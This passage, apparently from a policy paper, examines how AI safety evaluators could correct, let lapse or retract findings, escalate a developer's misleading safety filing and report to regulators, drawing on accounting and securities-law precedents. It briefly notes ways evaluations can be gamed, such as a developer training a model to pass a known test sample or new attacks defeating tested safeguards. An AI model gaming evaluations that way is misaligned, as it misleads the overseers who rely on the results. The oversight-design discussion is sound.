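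Retracting a report may also leave its readers waiting a long time for a replacement. In May 2024, the SEC barred the accounting firm BF Borgers after finding widespread audit failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors, and many needed their accounts audited again. One client, NEXT-ChemX, waited about a year for a new audit of its 2023 accounts because the replacement firm had taken on so many of Borgers' former clients, according to National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026). There are far fewer AI auditors than accounting firms. If a leading evaluator retracted several reports at once, regulators might go months without independent evidence on the models those reports covered. This is another reason to correct single findings where possible instead of retracting the whole report.

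### What California's exemption means for accountants

An accountant's audit of an AI developer would probably be an attestation engagement, for instance a report on the developer's claim that it follows its frontier AI framework. AS 2905 would not normally apply, because it covers audits of financial statements.

The older attestation rule on facts discovered after the report was weak. PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, in a version that applied until the end of 2016, said that an accountant who learned of such facts "may wish to consider" the audit rule. The AICPA now has a firmer rule in AT-C 205, its standard for examinations, which are the most thorough type of attestation engagement. O'Reilly's guide to the standard, *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, has a part on these facts. AT-C 205 does not require accountants to keep looking for them after the date of the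 report, but accountants should respond appropriately if they learn of any that might have caused them to revise it.

AB 1405 defers to the accounting profession's standards for licensed accountants, and those standards expressly require them to act on later discoveries. The bill does not expressly impose this duty on other registered auditors. According to the official summary reproduced by CalMatters, the bill's exemption for accountants applies only "if certain requirements are met", so an accountant who ignored the attestation standards would have difficulty claiming it.

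The difference may be smaller in practice, because "respond appropriately" could mean a public retraction or just a conversation with the developer. An accountant who wanted more detailed instructions could borrow them from the AICPA's rule for financial audits, but AT-C 205 does not require the six steps of AS 2905 for attestation work. Still, a nonprofit evaluator that left a false report in circulation could argue that no rule had expressly required it to act, which an accountant could not.

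### How certifiers suspend and withdraw certificates

Product certifiers have to deal with changes as well as mistakes, because people read a certificate as a statement that the product meets the standard now. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, a certifier that confirms a product no longer meets the requirements has to choose whether to keep the certificate in force on conditions, narrow its scope, suspend it while the company fixes the problem, or withdraw it. If the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, it also has to update its public information so that nobody thinks the product is still certified.

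The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has similar rules for notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to assess high-risk AI systems. Under Article 44, a notified body that finds that a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Article 45 requires the body to inform the authority that supervises it of its decision.

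These certificates are for high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers train, so the rules do not give frontier auditors a duty. They do offer two useful ideas: suspension and a public record of each certificate's status. Suspension would let an AI auditor warn readers about a doubtful finding before deciding whether to retract it. The auditor could also keep a web page that listed every report as current, under review, corrected, expired or retracted, so that a regulator holding an old copy could quickly check its status.

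Certifiers can do this because they normally monitor what they certify. Many AI evaluators lose access when the engagement ends and may not hear about a change for months. An evaluator without continuing access could list a report as current only up to a stated date.

### Reports that were wrong and reports that have expired

AS 2905 applies only to facts that existed on the date of the report. If a company's biggest customer goes bankrupt the following month, last year's accounts were still right. For AI, this limit leaves out much of the problem, since an accurate finding may hold for only a few weeks. The brewery case suggests a broader duty, which would also require the auditor to speak up when it knew a finding had become false and people were relying on it.

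Corrections are still worth separating from notices of expiry. Evaluators will probably be more willing to publish a notice of expiry, because they don't have to admit a mistake. Readers also need to know which one they are looking at. If a finding was wrong, a regulator may have to reconsider decisions it has already made, whereas an expired finding affects only decisions made from the date of the change.

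| New information | Was the finding right on its date? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's grading program miscounted refusals | No | Correct the figure and recheck other reports that used the program |
| The developer had described its safeguards falsely | No, if the finding relied on the description | Redo the finding or retract it |
| A new attack defeats the safeguards that the evaluator tested | Yes as a record of the tests; no as a claim that the safeguards are robust | Keep the results and correct the broader conclusion |
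| The developer released a new version of the model | Yes | Mark the finding as expired for the new version |
| The developer switched off a safeguard | Yes | Mark the finding as expired and warn readers at once |

The new attack is the hardest of these cases. The weakness existed when the evaluator ran its tests, so AS 2905 would treat it as a fact existing on the date of the report. But the evaluator may have done nothing wrong, because people keep finding new ways to get around safeguards or bring out abilities a model already had, as OpenAI did with its harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can reduce the need for corrections by reporting what they tried. For example, "our testers did not get past the safeguards in 40 hours" remains true after someone else succeeds, unlike a claim that the safeguards are secure.

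### Letting findings lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and validity conditions, and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A finding about safeguards might be valid for one named version of a model, with certain filters switched on, for no more than six months. The auditor would not have to accuse anyone or reveal anything confidential when the finding lapsed. Regulators would also know from the start when to ask for a new one.

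Specifying when a finding should expire is difficult. Suppose a developer changes its model every two weeks and an evaluation takes six. If any change invalidated a finding, it would expire before the evaluator could publish it. If findings expired only when the model was renamed, one could remain valid even after the developer removed half of the safeguards. A better approach would be to have the developer rerun a small sample of the tests after each update, and to treat the finding as valid as long as the results stay within a stated range. The evaluator should choose the sample and keep it secret, since a developer that knew it could train the model to pass.

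Some findings should also expire sooner than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments for what changes slowly, such as a company's governance, and continuous automated monitoring for what changes quickly, such as how a model behaves through its API. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt a separate review. A finding about how a safety team reports to the board could reasonably remain valid for a year, unless the company reorganised.

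A developer could also exploit automatic expiry. If an evaluator reported that a model's safeguards were poor, the developer could make a small change and announce that the finding no longer applied. Unfavourable findings should therefore lapse only when new tests show that the problem has gone, or at least carry a note that nobody has tested the claimed repair.

Auditors still need a duty to correct their reports even if findings expire when their validity conditions fail. A finding that was wrong from the start may meet all of its conditions. Someone also has to notice when a condition fails, and for models that only the developer's staff use, that is usually the developer. Validity conditions would work much better if the contract required the developer to tell the auditor about any change that might cause one to fail.

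### METR's revision of its time horizons

METR corrected its own time-horizon estimates in March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* examined how METR's statistical choices affected these estimates. A fix that month cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, including figures METR had published in January. The estimates changed because METR had found a better way to calculate them, not because the models had changed.

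A 20% cut may make little difference to the assessment of a single model. It would lower METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, which is still well inside METR's original range. A regulator would have little reason to change its mind unless it had set a threshold between the two figures.

The effect on the trend could be more important. Suppose the time horizon of the best models had grown eightfold over some period, or three doublings. If the correction lowered the latest estimate by 20% and left the earliest unchanged, the growth would be 6.4-fold, or about 2.7 doublings. Each doubling would then have taken about 12% longer than the evaluator first reported. An official using the trend to predict when models would reach a dangerous level would need to know this, even if the correction for each model looked minor.

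METR could make the change without asking a developer to revise anything, because the estimates were its own. But other people may still be quoting the January figures, and an official who copied one into a memo may not see the revised table on METR's website. When an evaluator revises a figure that it knows a regulator is using, it should notify the regulator directly. It should also keep the old figure visible beside the new one, with both dates, so that readers can tell which one an earlier decision relied on.

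### A correction notice for the invented case

In the invented case, the developer left the 70% result for extended conversations out of its filing. Suppose instead that the evaluator's own summary had left it out, and the developer had quoted the summary accurately. The evaluator would be responsible for the misleading statement and would have to correct it, even if the full results were in an appendix.

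The notice should give the missing result and explain how it changes the conclusion. It should also say which parts of the report still stand, so that readers do not discard the rest. If the developer had a legitimate reason to keep the 70% figure confidential, the evaluator could leave it out and warn readers not to rely on the summary. Otherwise, it might write:

> **Correction to our safeguards evaluation**
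>
> Please do not rely on the statement in our summary that the developer's safeguards blocked 98% of dangerous requests. That result is for single requests only. In extended conversations, the safeguards blocked 70%, and we should have included both results in the summary. The 70% result is below the 95% standard in the developer's framework, but we have not determined whether that standard applies to extended conversations. Both results are for the model and safeguard versions described in our report, and we have not tested later versions. Our other findings have not changed. We have sent this notice to the developer and the state agency, and have asked the developer to forward it to everyone else who received the summary.

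## Asking the developer to correct its claim, and resigning if it refuses

In the original version of the invented case, the evaluator's report was accurate and gave both results, but the developer told the agency only about the 98%. The evaluator has nothing of its own to correct, and it cannot amend the developer's filing. It has to ask the developer to amend it, and decide what to do if the developer refuses.

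### A procedure for asking

The rules for American securities lawyers are a useful model, because they apply to professionals who find that a client may be misleading the public. An AI auditor could follow a similar procedure:

1. The auditor writes to the person responsible for the claim and to the developer's chief lawyer. It quotes the claim, sets out the evidence, proposes a correction and gives a deadline.
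2. The developer corrects the claim, explains why it thinks the claim is right, or asks for more time.
3. If the answer is late or inadequate, the auditor takes the problem to the chief executive and to a board committee whose members do not work for the company.
4. The auditor decides whether the final answer is good enough, and records its decision and reasons.
5. If the developer still refuses to correct a material claim, the auditor resigns, unless it has good reason to stay and can publish its disagreement.

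A refusal is easier to interpret when the auditor has proposed exact wording, such as adding "and 70% of extended conversations" to the claim. A developer that refuses this addition has chosen to leave the figure out, whereas it might reject a vague complaint because it didn't understand it.

The developer needs a real chance to answer, because the auditor may have missed something. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. An auditor can show that it followed this recommendation by publishing what it changed and why, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

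The auditor also needs a way to judge the developer's answer. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), proposed rules for securities lawyers, contained a definition that would work for AI. A company's response was "appropriate" if it gave the lawyer a reasonable basis to believe that there was no violation, or that the company had taken suitable steps to stop, prevent or rectify one. A company could, for example, show the lawyer an opinion from a reputable law firm addressing the lawyer's concerns, but it could not simply reply that there was no cause for concern. An AI developer could likewise answer with new test results or the relevant passage of its framework, but an assurance that its safety team is comfortable would not be enough.

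The SEC expected the company's chief legal officer to investigate and did not expect the lawyer to do so before reporting, since outside lawyers often lack the necessary records and access to staff. An evaluator is usually in the same position, because it knows its own test results but not who wrote the sentence in the filing, or why. But the officer who investigates may have approved the claim, so the proposal let a lawyer go straight to the directors when reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, for instance because they seemed to be involved. The SEC warned that telling the people responsible might allow them to destroy evidence.

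Escalation helps only if someone on the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. This may be a problem at AI companies where the founders still dominate. The American Bar Association (2002), the main American lawyers' association, pointed out that reporting up a company assumes the board can and will do its job. Some AI developers are building suitable structures. The voluntary White House Accord includes a board committee, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that internal auditors who report directly to the board could provide this assurance. These auditors could also carry an outside auditor's warning to the directors. The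 audit contract should name the committee in advance, so that nobody has to argue about it during a dispute.

The auditor should record the date of each exchange with the developer, who took part and what they said. It should also record why it accepted or rejected the developer's answer. Reasons for accepting matter because most disputes will probably end with an explanation or a small correction. If a regulator later asks why the auditor kept quiet, the record will show whether it had a good reason.

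### How long to wait

A slow exchange could easily outlast the decision it was meant to inform. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. If the auditor and developer spent two months exchanging letters, they would use up more than half of that interval. The auditor should therefore work backwards from the date when a regulator or customer will act on the claim. One workable schedule, in business days, would be:

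| Stage | No release planned | Release in three weeks | Release in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first answer | 10 days | 3 days | Same day |
| Answer from the chief executive and board committee | 10 days | 5 days | Next day |
| Auditor's decision and final warning | 5 days | 2 days | Before the release |
| Total | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 days |

With three weeks to go, this schedule leaves others a week to react if the auditor resigns. With only two days, the auditor should write to everyone at once. The SEC took a similar view of urgent filings, explaining that if a company was about to file a materially false document the next day, a lawyer might have to treat silence as an inadequate response and go to the directors.

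If two days is too short to settle a technical disagreement, the auditor can ask the developer to remove the disputed sentence while both sides check it. This need not delay the model's release. A delay would be harder to avoid if the developer's own framework made the release conditional on the claim, for instance by requiring safeguards to meet a certain standard first.

Deadlines should apply to the auditor too. A developer could fairly complain if an auditor had doubts for a month but raised them only the night before a launch. If officials are already relying on the claim, the longest schedule is too slow even when no release is planned.

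### Where other professions stop

An American tax adviser who knows of an error or omission in a client's tax return or other document must promptly tell the client and explain the consequences. Section 10.21 of Treasury Circular 230, reproduced in the eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2002), sets out this duty. It does not require the adviser to resign or to tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An adviser who wilfully ignores the duty can face sanctions under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations subject to sanction* (2007).

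Telling the client about an error would be a sensible minimum duty for AI auditors. It takes little effort, reveals nothing to outsiders and would fix many honest mistakes. It works less well when the client ignores the advice. The eCFR text also requires tax advisers to hand over records that the IRS properly requests, unless they reasonably believe the records are privileged, so an official who suspects an error can pursue it, whereas an AI regulator would often not know there was anything to request.

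Securities lawyers have to go further. The SEC's Part 205 rules, adopted in 2003, require a lawyer with evidence of a material violation to report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. A lawyer who doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time must go to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board. A company can also set up a special compliance committee to receive such reports. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), neither the lawyer nor the company has to report the evidence outside the company, although Part 205 permits lawyers to disclose some confidences to the SEC. These are minimum standards, and the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before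 the Commission* (2003) let states add duties consistent with them.

Lawyers' general ethics rules sometimes require them to resign. State courts adopt these rules, mostly following the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.2(d) forbids lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. Rule 4.1 forbids them to knowingly withhold a material fact from others when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule prohibits disclosure. Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to withdraw if continuing would break the ethics rules or other law. A 2023 amendment to Rule 1.16 also expressly requires withdrawal when a client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained the limits on what a lawyer may do.

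These rules depend on whether the lawyer would be helping the client do wrong. An evaluator whose name appears beside a misleading figure is arguably helping the developer in this way, but one that notices a false claim about something it never examined is not. The threshold of crime or fraud is too high for AI auditors, however, because an honest developer that refuses to change its wording can badly mislead a regulator.

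The international ethics code for accountants has a broader rule, which covers clients' actual or suspected breaches of law. A financial auditor must raise the problem with management and, where appropriate, the board, and advise them to deal with it. If they respond poorly, the auditor has to consider further action, which may include resigning or informing an authority. The auditor cannot resign as a substitute for taking the other steps. Accountants who do other work for a client have lighter duties, and an accountant examining an AI developer's safety claims would probably be in this group. The rule is also limited to actual or suspected breaches of law, so it might not apply to a statement that misled a regulator but qualified for Illinois's exemption for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

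The accountants' approach suits AI auditors better than the lawyers' rules do. A lawyer represents the client and often defends it against the government. An auditor's job is to tell other people whether they can believe the client, which is hard to do if every warning stays inside the company.

### Noisy withdrawal: the SEC's proposal and its fate

An auditor can resign silently, ending its engagement without telling anyone outside the company. The developer may then go on citing the auditor's work, and a regulator may assume that the auditor is still engaged. In a noisy withdrawal, the auditor resigns and gives notice that it disowns earlier work or statements, without necessarily revealing why. Under an official comment to Model Rule 1.2, a lawyer may sometimes have to withdraw this way, because resigning alone may not be enough to avoid assisting a fraud.

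The SEC came close to requiring noisy withdrawal in 2002, after two decades of argument about what lawyers should do when a client misleads investors. In a 1981 case, two lawyers, Carter and Johnson, had failed to correct misstatements in a client's press releases and filings. The SEC did not punish them, because existing ethical standards did not clearly forbid their conduct. But it announced that in future, a lawyer who learned of a client's substantial and continuing failure to meet its disclosure duties would have to act promptly to end it. The lawyer could start with advice but might have to go to the board. The bar strongly objected to this standard.

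After the collapse of Enron, Congress ordered the SEC to write minimum standards for securities lawyers, including a duty to report violations up the company. The proposal of 21 November 2002 added a duty for when that failed. It applied to an outside lawyer who had reported a violation without getting an appropriate response, and who reasonably believed that the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial harm. The lawyer would have had to:

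- resign at once, telling the client that the reason was "professional considerations";
- notify the SEC within one business day, in the same terms;
- promptly disown anything in the company's filings that the lawyer had helped prepare and believed might be materially false or misleading.

The SEC would have learned which document to distrust without learning any of the client's secrets. In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs, but they too would have had to disown the document. If the violation was over, outside and in-house lawyers could have chosen whether to take these steps. The company's chief legal officer would have had to tell any replacement lawyer that the previous one left because of professional considerations.

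The SEC reported that more commenters opposed the plan than supported it. Some argued that Congress had not authorised it, or that it would intrude on the states' regulation of lawyers. Foreign lawyers feared that it would make them break confidentiality laws at home. The American Bar Association warned that it would damage trust between lawyers and clients, reduce compliance with the law and disrupt securities markets unnecessarily. Supporters replied that a duty to report internally would achieve little if the company could refuse to act.

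Several of these objections are weaker for AI auditors. A developer has no reason to expect an independent auditor to defend it as a lawyer would, and a new statute could settle the question of authority. But some commenters predicted that clients would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear about a violation, and that objection remains serious. AI developers can exclude auditors even more easily, since they often control which employees and systems an evaluator may see. A noisy-withdrawal rule would therefore work better alongside a right of access that the developer cannot quietly reduce.

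The risk of unfair damage also applies here. A vague notice protects the developer's secrets but can lead readers to assume the worst. If a well-known evaluator left a frontier developer for "professional considerations", many people might assume it had found a dangerous model, even if the dispute was over one sentence. The notice should at least identify the statement the auditor no longer supports.

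In January 2003, the SEC adopted the duty to report up within the company and asked for more comments on noisy withdrawal. It also proposed an alternative to noisy withdrawal, under which the lawyer would still have to resign but the company would have to disclose the resignation publicly within two business days. If the company failed to do so, the lawyer could tell the SEC. The alternative required stronger evidence before the lawyer had to resign, and dropped the duty to disown documents. Public disclosure had a clear advantage for investors, who might never have heard about a notice sent only to the SEC.

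The American Bar Association opposed both versions in an April 2003 letter. It argued that the changes already adopted should prove effective (Moser and Keller, 2004, *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*). The SEC adopted neither version. Almost 20 years later, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, complained that the duty to report up within the company was still the only standard the SEC had adopted under the law. She added that the agency had never brought a case finding a violation of that standard (Lee, 2022, *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*).

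Lawyers may have followed the rule despite the lack of cases, because a successful report would usually stay inside the company. But the lack of cases does show how hard such a rule is to enforce when nobody outside the company learns that the duty arose. Noisy withdrawal would have given the SEC that information, but the agency never tried it, so the predictions on both sides remain untested.

### Making an auditor's departure public

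American financial auditors leave more publicly than lawyers do. When the auditor of a company that reports to the SEC resigns or is dismissed, the company must file a notice on Form 8-K within four business days. The notice must disclose certain disagreements with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, and whether the auditor had told the company it could no longer rely on what management said. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly.

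Without the letter, a company could describe a serious dispute with its auditor as a routine change. But the rule lets the company omit why the auditor left if there was no disagreement or other event of the kinds it lists.

In the United Kingdom, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the auditor of a public interest company, such as a listed company or a bank, to send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. Unless the auditor states that nothing needs the attention of shareholders or creditors, the company has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts or ask a court to block its circulation. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to gain needless publicity for something defamatory.

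The British rule would probably suit AI better, because a developer would not get to frame the dispute first. An AI version would need the same brief check for confidential details as a correction notice. Many people study a listed company's filings, but a notice on a small evaluator's website might go unseen, so California's planned registry of AI auditors would be a natural place to list departures.

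Any such rule should also apply to dismissals. Otherwise, a developer that received a final warning could immediately fire the auditor and describe the change as the end of a contract. In the American notice, the company must also disclose whether it had recently consulted its new auditor about the subject of a disagreement with the old one. AI developers could make the same disclosure, which would help readers spot a company that had shopped for a more favorable opinion.

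### Should the auditor have to resign?

When an auditor resigns, the developer can no longer use the auditor's continued presence to suggest approval. A developer that might ignore a letter also has more reason to negotiate if losing the auditor would delay a legally required audit or attract public questions. A duty to resign protects an auditor that wants to work for other developers, because it can explain that it had to leave and was not simply being difficult.

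But resigning ends the auditor's access just when the dispute suggests that the developer needs close scrutiny. The developer may then hire a more lenient auditor. In the worst case, a company could get rid of an auditor it found troublesome by refusing to make a small correction. Experienced AI auditors are also scarce, so a good replacement would be hard to find.

Requiring auditors to hand over information to their successors would partly address this problem. The accountants' ethics code requires a financial auditor that has withdrawn because of a breach of law to give a proposed successor, on request, the facts it needs to know about the breach, even without the client's consent, unless the law forbids it. An AI auditor could give its warning letters and the developer's replies to a successor that accepts the same confidentiality terms. A lenient successor might still take the job, but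 it could not later claim that it had no reason to doubt the statement.

A public notice would warn people who would never see the handover file. It might also deter a lenient auditor from taking over, since readers would expect the new auditor to explain how it had resolved the dispute.

The auditor can instead stay and issue a qualified report, which accepts most of the developer's account but states clearly which claim the auditor does not accept. This keeps the auditor involved and gives readers more information than a vague resignation. It is especially suitable when the dispute concerns a single sentence that does not cast doubt on the rest of the audit. But it works only if the developer allows the auditor to publish the qualification and the regulator sees it. A reservation deep in a confidential report would not correct a sentence in a public system card.

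An auditor can also withdraw from only part of the work. Under the SEC alternative, lawyers employed by the company would have kept their jobs but stopped working on anything connected with the violation. The SEC also asked whether outside lawyers should have to drop the client completely or only the disputed matter. An embedded evaluator could similarly refuse further work on a disputed safeguards claim but continue to monitor a training run. The developer would have to make clear that the evaluator no longer supported its work on safeguards.

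A limited duty to resign therefore seems better than an automatic one. An auditor should have to resign if it can no longer trust what the developer tells it, or if the developer will not let it publish its disagreement. Trust matters most at AAL-1, the level with the least independent checking. If neither condition applies, the auditor should be able to stay, provided it records its reasons and qualifies its report.

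### The invented case, from notice to resignation

Suppose the developer in the invented case files its statement on 26 February 2027 and plans to release the model on 23 March. Its contract with the evaluator requires the developer to send the evaluator a copy of any filing that cites the evaluator's work. The contract also lets the evaluator publish a short notice if it resigns, but the developer must approve anything that contains test results.

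| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The evaluator receives the filing and sees that the 70% result is missing. It checks a sample of the conversations and confirms the result. |
| Tuesday 2 March | It writes to the developer's head of safety and chief lawyer. It proposes a new sentence giving both results and asks for an answer by Friday. |
| Friday 5 March | The developer refuses. It argues that the sentence is true and that the 95% standard in its framework covers only single requests. The evaluator accepts that the framework is unclear and withdraws any suggestion that the developer broke it. It still thinks the filing gives the agency too high an opinion of the safeguards, so it writes to the chief executive and the board's safety committee. |
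| Friday 12 March | The committee replies that it sees no cause for concern, but gives no reasons. The developer also refuses to let the evaluator publish the 70% result in a qualified report. |
| Monday 15 March | The evaluator records why it considers the omission material and the answers inadequate. It warns the developer that it will resign the next day unless the developer amends the filing. |
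| Tuesday 16 March | The developer does not amend the filing. The evaluator resigns, tells the developer to stop citing its work in this way, and publishes a notice. It sends the agency a copy. |
| Tuesday 23 March | The developer releases the model as planned. |
| Wednesday 31 March | A possible successor asks why the evaluator left. With the developer's permission, which the contract guarantees, the evaluator hands over the letters and its test records. |

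The notice could read:

> We have resigned from our evaluation of the developer's safeguards. We do not support the description of our results in its filing of 26 February 2027, because that description is incomplete. Anyone relying on it should ask the developer for our full report, which we have not retracted.

The notice contains no test results and no accusation that the developer was dishonest or broke its framework. But the agency has a week before the release to ask for the report, and it knows which sentence to check against the report. If the evaluator had resigned silently, the agency would probably have kept believing that an outside evaluator endorsed the 98% figure.

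## Telling the regulator

The evaluator in the invented case could warn the state agency because its contract let it publish a notice when it resigned. Many auditors will have no such clause, and a developer that has just misled a regulator has little reason to grant one. American financial auditors do not need the client's consent to warn a regulator. Since 1996, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required them to report some illegal acts to the SEC if the company neither deals with the problem nor tells the SEC itself.

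### How Section 10A works

The duty begins when an accounting firm auditing a public company comes across information indicating that the company has broken a law, or may have. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, it informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
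3. It reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.
4. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor has not received a copy by then, it must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day.
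6. An auditor that resigns must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has until the end of Wednesday to act. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so an argument with management could go on for months before the board receives the report.

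In step 5, the auditor can choose whether to keep the client but must report either way. When the SEC wrote its rules for the new law, it warned auditors that resigning would not free them from reporting (Journal of Accountancy, 1997).

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends under step 5 or 6. Under the SEC's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, the same protection applies if the company submits the auditor's report with its own notice. But the SEC can still take action against the auditor, the protection does not cover a warning the auditor sends outside this procedure, and the company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

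### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

Auditors made little use of the procedure at first. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 29 reports up to 15 May 2003, only six of them from before mid-December 1999 (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2003). By comparison, companies filed about 2,800 notices of auditor changes in the 2002 fiscal year alone.

The SEC told GAO that it investigated every report. It had brought enforcement actions against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company was tiny or had gone out of business. Other companies fixed the problem after talking to the SEC, for example by having someone review their quarterly accounts.

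The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, thought the number was low mainly because companies usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. If so, the duty was working well, because the threat of a report was enough to make companies act. But the AICPA had not studied the question, and some auditors had clearly kept quiet when they should have reported. By May 2003, the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Six had settled, and five of those auditors had accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

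The count does not measure how often auditors stayed silent without getting caught. It is also more than 20 years old and ends within a year of the audit reforms that followed Enron's collapse.

### The British duty on auditors of financial firms

British auditors of banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms have a broader duty. *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001) requires an auditor to tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a relevant requirement and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator's decision on whether to use its powers. The auditor must also report if it reasonably believes that the firm may go out of business, or if the auditor has information that may matter to whether the firm still meets the conditions for its authorisation.

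ICAEW, one of the main British accounting bodies, reminds auditors in *Auditors’ obligations to report to the FCA* (2024) that they do not have to prove a breach. A report made in good faith does not violate the auditor's duty of confidentiality, provided the auditor believes the information is relevant to the regulator.

| | Section 10A | UK duty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A likely illegal act that has a material effect on the accounts and that the company has not dealt with | A reasonable belief that there may be a breach that matters to the regulator, or that the firm's authorisation or survival may be in doubt |
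| Who hears first | Management and the audit committee, then the board | The regulations do not require the auditor to go to the firm first |
| Deadline | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | None in the regulations |
| After the auditor leaves | It must still send a report that was already due | The duty continues for what it learned as auditor |
| Protection | No private lawsuits over the report | No breach of confidentiality if made in good faith |

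ICAEW issued its reminder because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the regulators that receive these reports, had just sanctioned an audit firm for failing to report. This was the FCA's first such sanction, although the duty had been in force since December 2001. As in America, the earlier absence of penalties could mean either that auditors reported faithfully or that nobody noticed when they did not.

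The details of the British system may change. A 2023 Act provides for revoking the 2001 regulations, but this had not taken effect by February 2024. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets British auditing standards, has proposed a new standard on reporting to outside authorities, *Proposed ISA (UK) 270* (2026).

### The American attempt to widen auditors' duties

In June 2023, the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, proposed that auditors do more to identify, evaluate and communicate clients' breaches of law (PCAOB, 2023). The existing standard required auditors to identify breaches with a direct and material effect on the accounts. The proposal would have extended this to breaches with only an indirect effect, according to *PCAOB proposes increasing requirements for auditor vigilance* (Sherry, 2023).

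If a publicly traded AI developer misled a state about its models, this would usually affect its accounts only indirectly, through a fine or lost customers. Under the proposal, its financial auditor might have had to pay more attention to AI safety laws, in which few accountants are experts.

The only two accountants on the board dissented, partly because they thought the proposal would expand audits too far (Gibson Dunn, *Another Step in Seeking to Broaden the Scope of Public Company Audits*, 2023). Audit firms also criticised it, while some investor advocates supported it. In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump's election, the board announced that it would take no further action on the proposal that year (Ho, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, 2024). In May 2026, new leaders dropped nearly all of the board's pending projects (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit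 Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026).

Soon afterwards, in June 2026, the board asked the public whether it should revisit the subject (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). By November, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed a project to modernise the standard on clients' illegal acts and consider aligning it with Section 10A. Staff were still planning the work, so a new rule is probably some way off.

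The objection about scope was that auditors would have to look for more kinds of breach. An AI law could avoid much of this dispute by requiring auditors to report only what they come across in their normal work or while checking a developer's account of the auditors' findings.

### Adapting the two models to AI

Section 10A itself will rarely help with a misleading safety claim. It applies to accounting firms auditing a public company's financial statements, and many AI evaluators are not accountants and do not examine the accounts. Even a financial auditor that discovered a breach of the Illinois Act would often have nothing to report to the SEC. The largest penalty for a first violation is \$1 million, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. A fine that small would hardly ever be material to the accounts, though a breach that led to lawsuits or lost customers might be.

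An AI version would need a broader trigger than an illegal act, because a developer can mislead an agency through an honest mistake that breaks no law. The British test is a better starting point, since it depends on whether the information could affect what the regulator does. In the invented case, the 70% result would easily meet this test, even if the developer had acted in good faith and complied with its framework.

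The order of steps in Section 10A is worth keeping, though. It gives the company a last chance to correct its own filing, and a regulator normally learns more from a corrected filing than from an auditor's complaint about the original. The direct British route would be better when a release is only a day or two away, or when the people who would receive the warning seem to be responsible for the deception. An AI law could follow the American order by default but let the auditor go straight to the agency in those cases.

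### Confidentiality and whistleblower protection

Illinois lets a developer impose confidentiality on its auditor, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text has no express exception for an auditor that wants to warn the state. An auditor could argue that the Act allows such restrictions only to protect certain interests, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and that warning officials not to trust one sentence threatens none of them. But the list also includes "confidential business information", which a developer would interpret broadly, so an auditor that relied on this argument would be taking a serious risk.

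The Act's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the Act, the developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General or a federal authority. It also may not retaliate against them.

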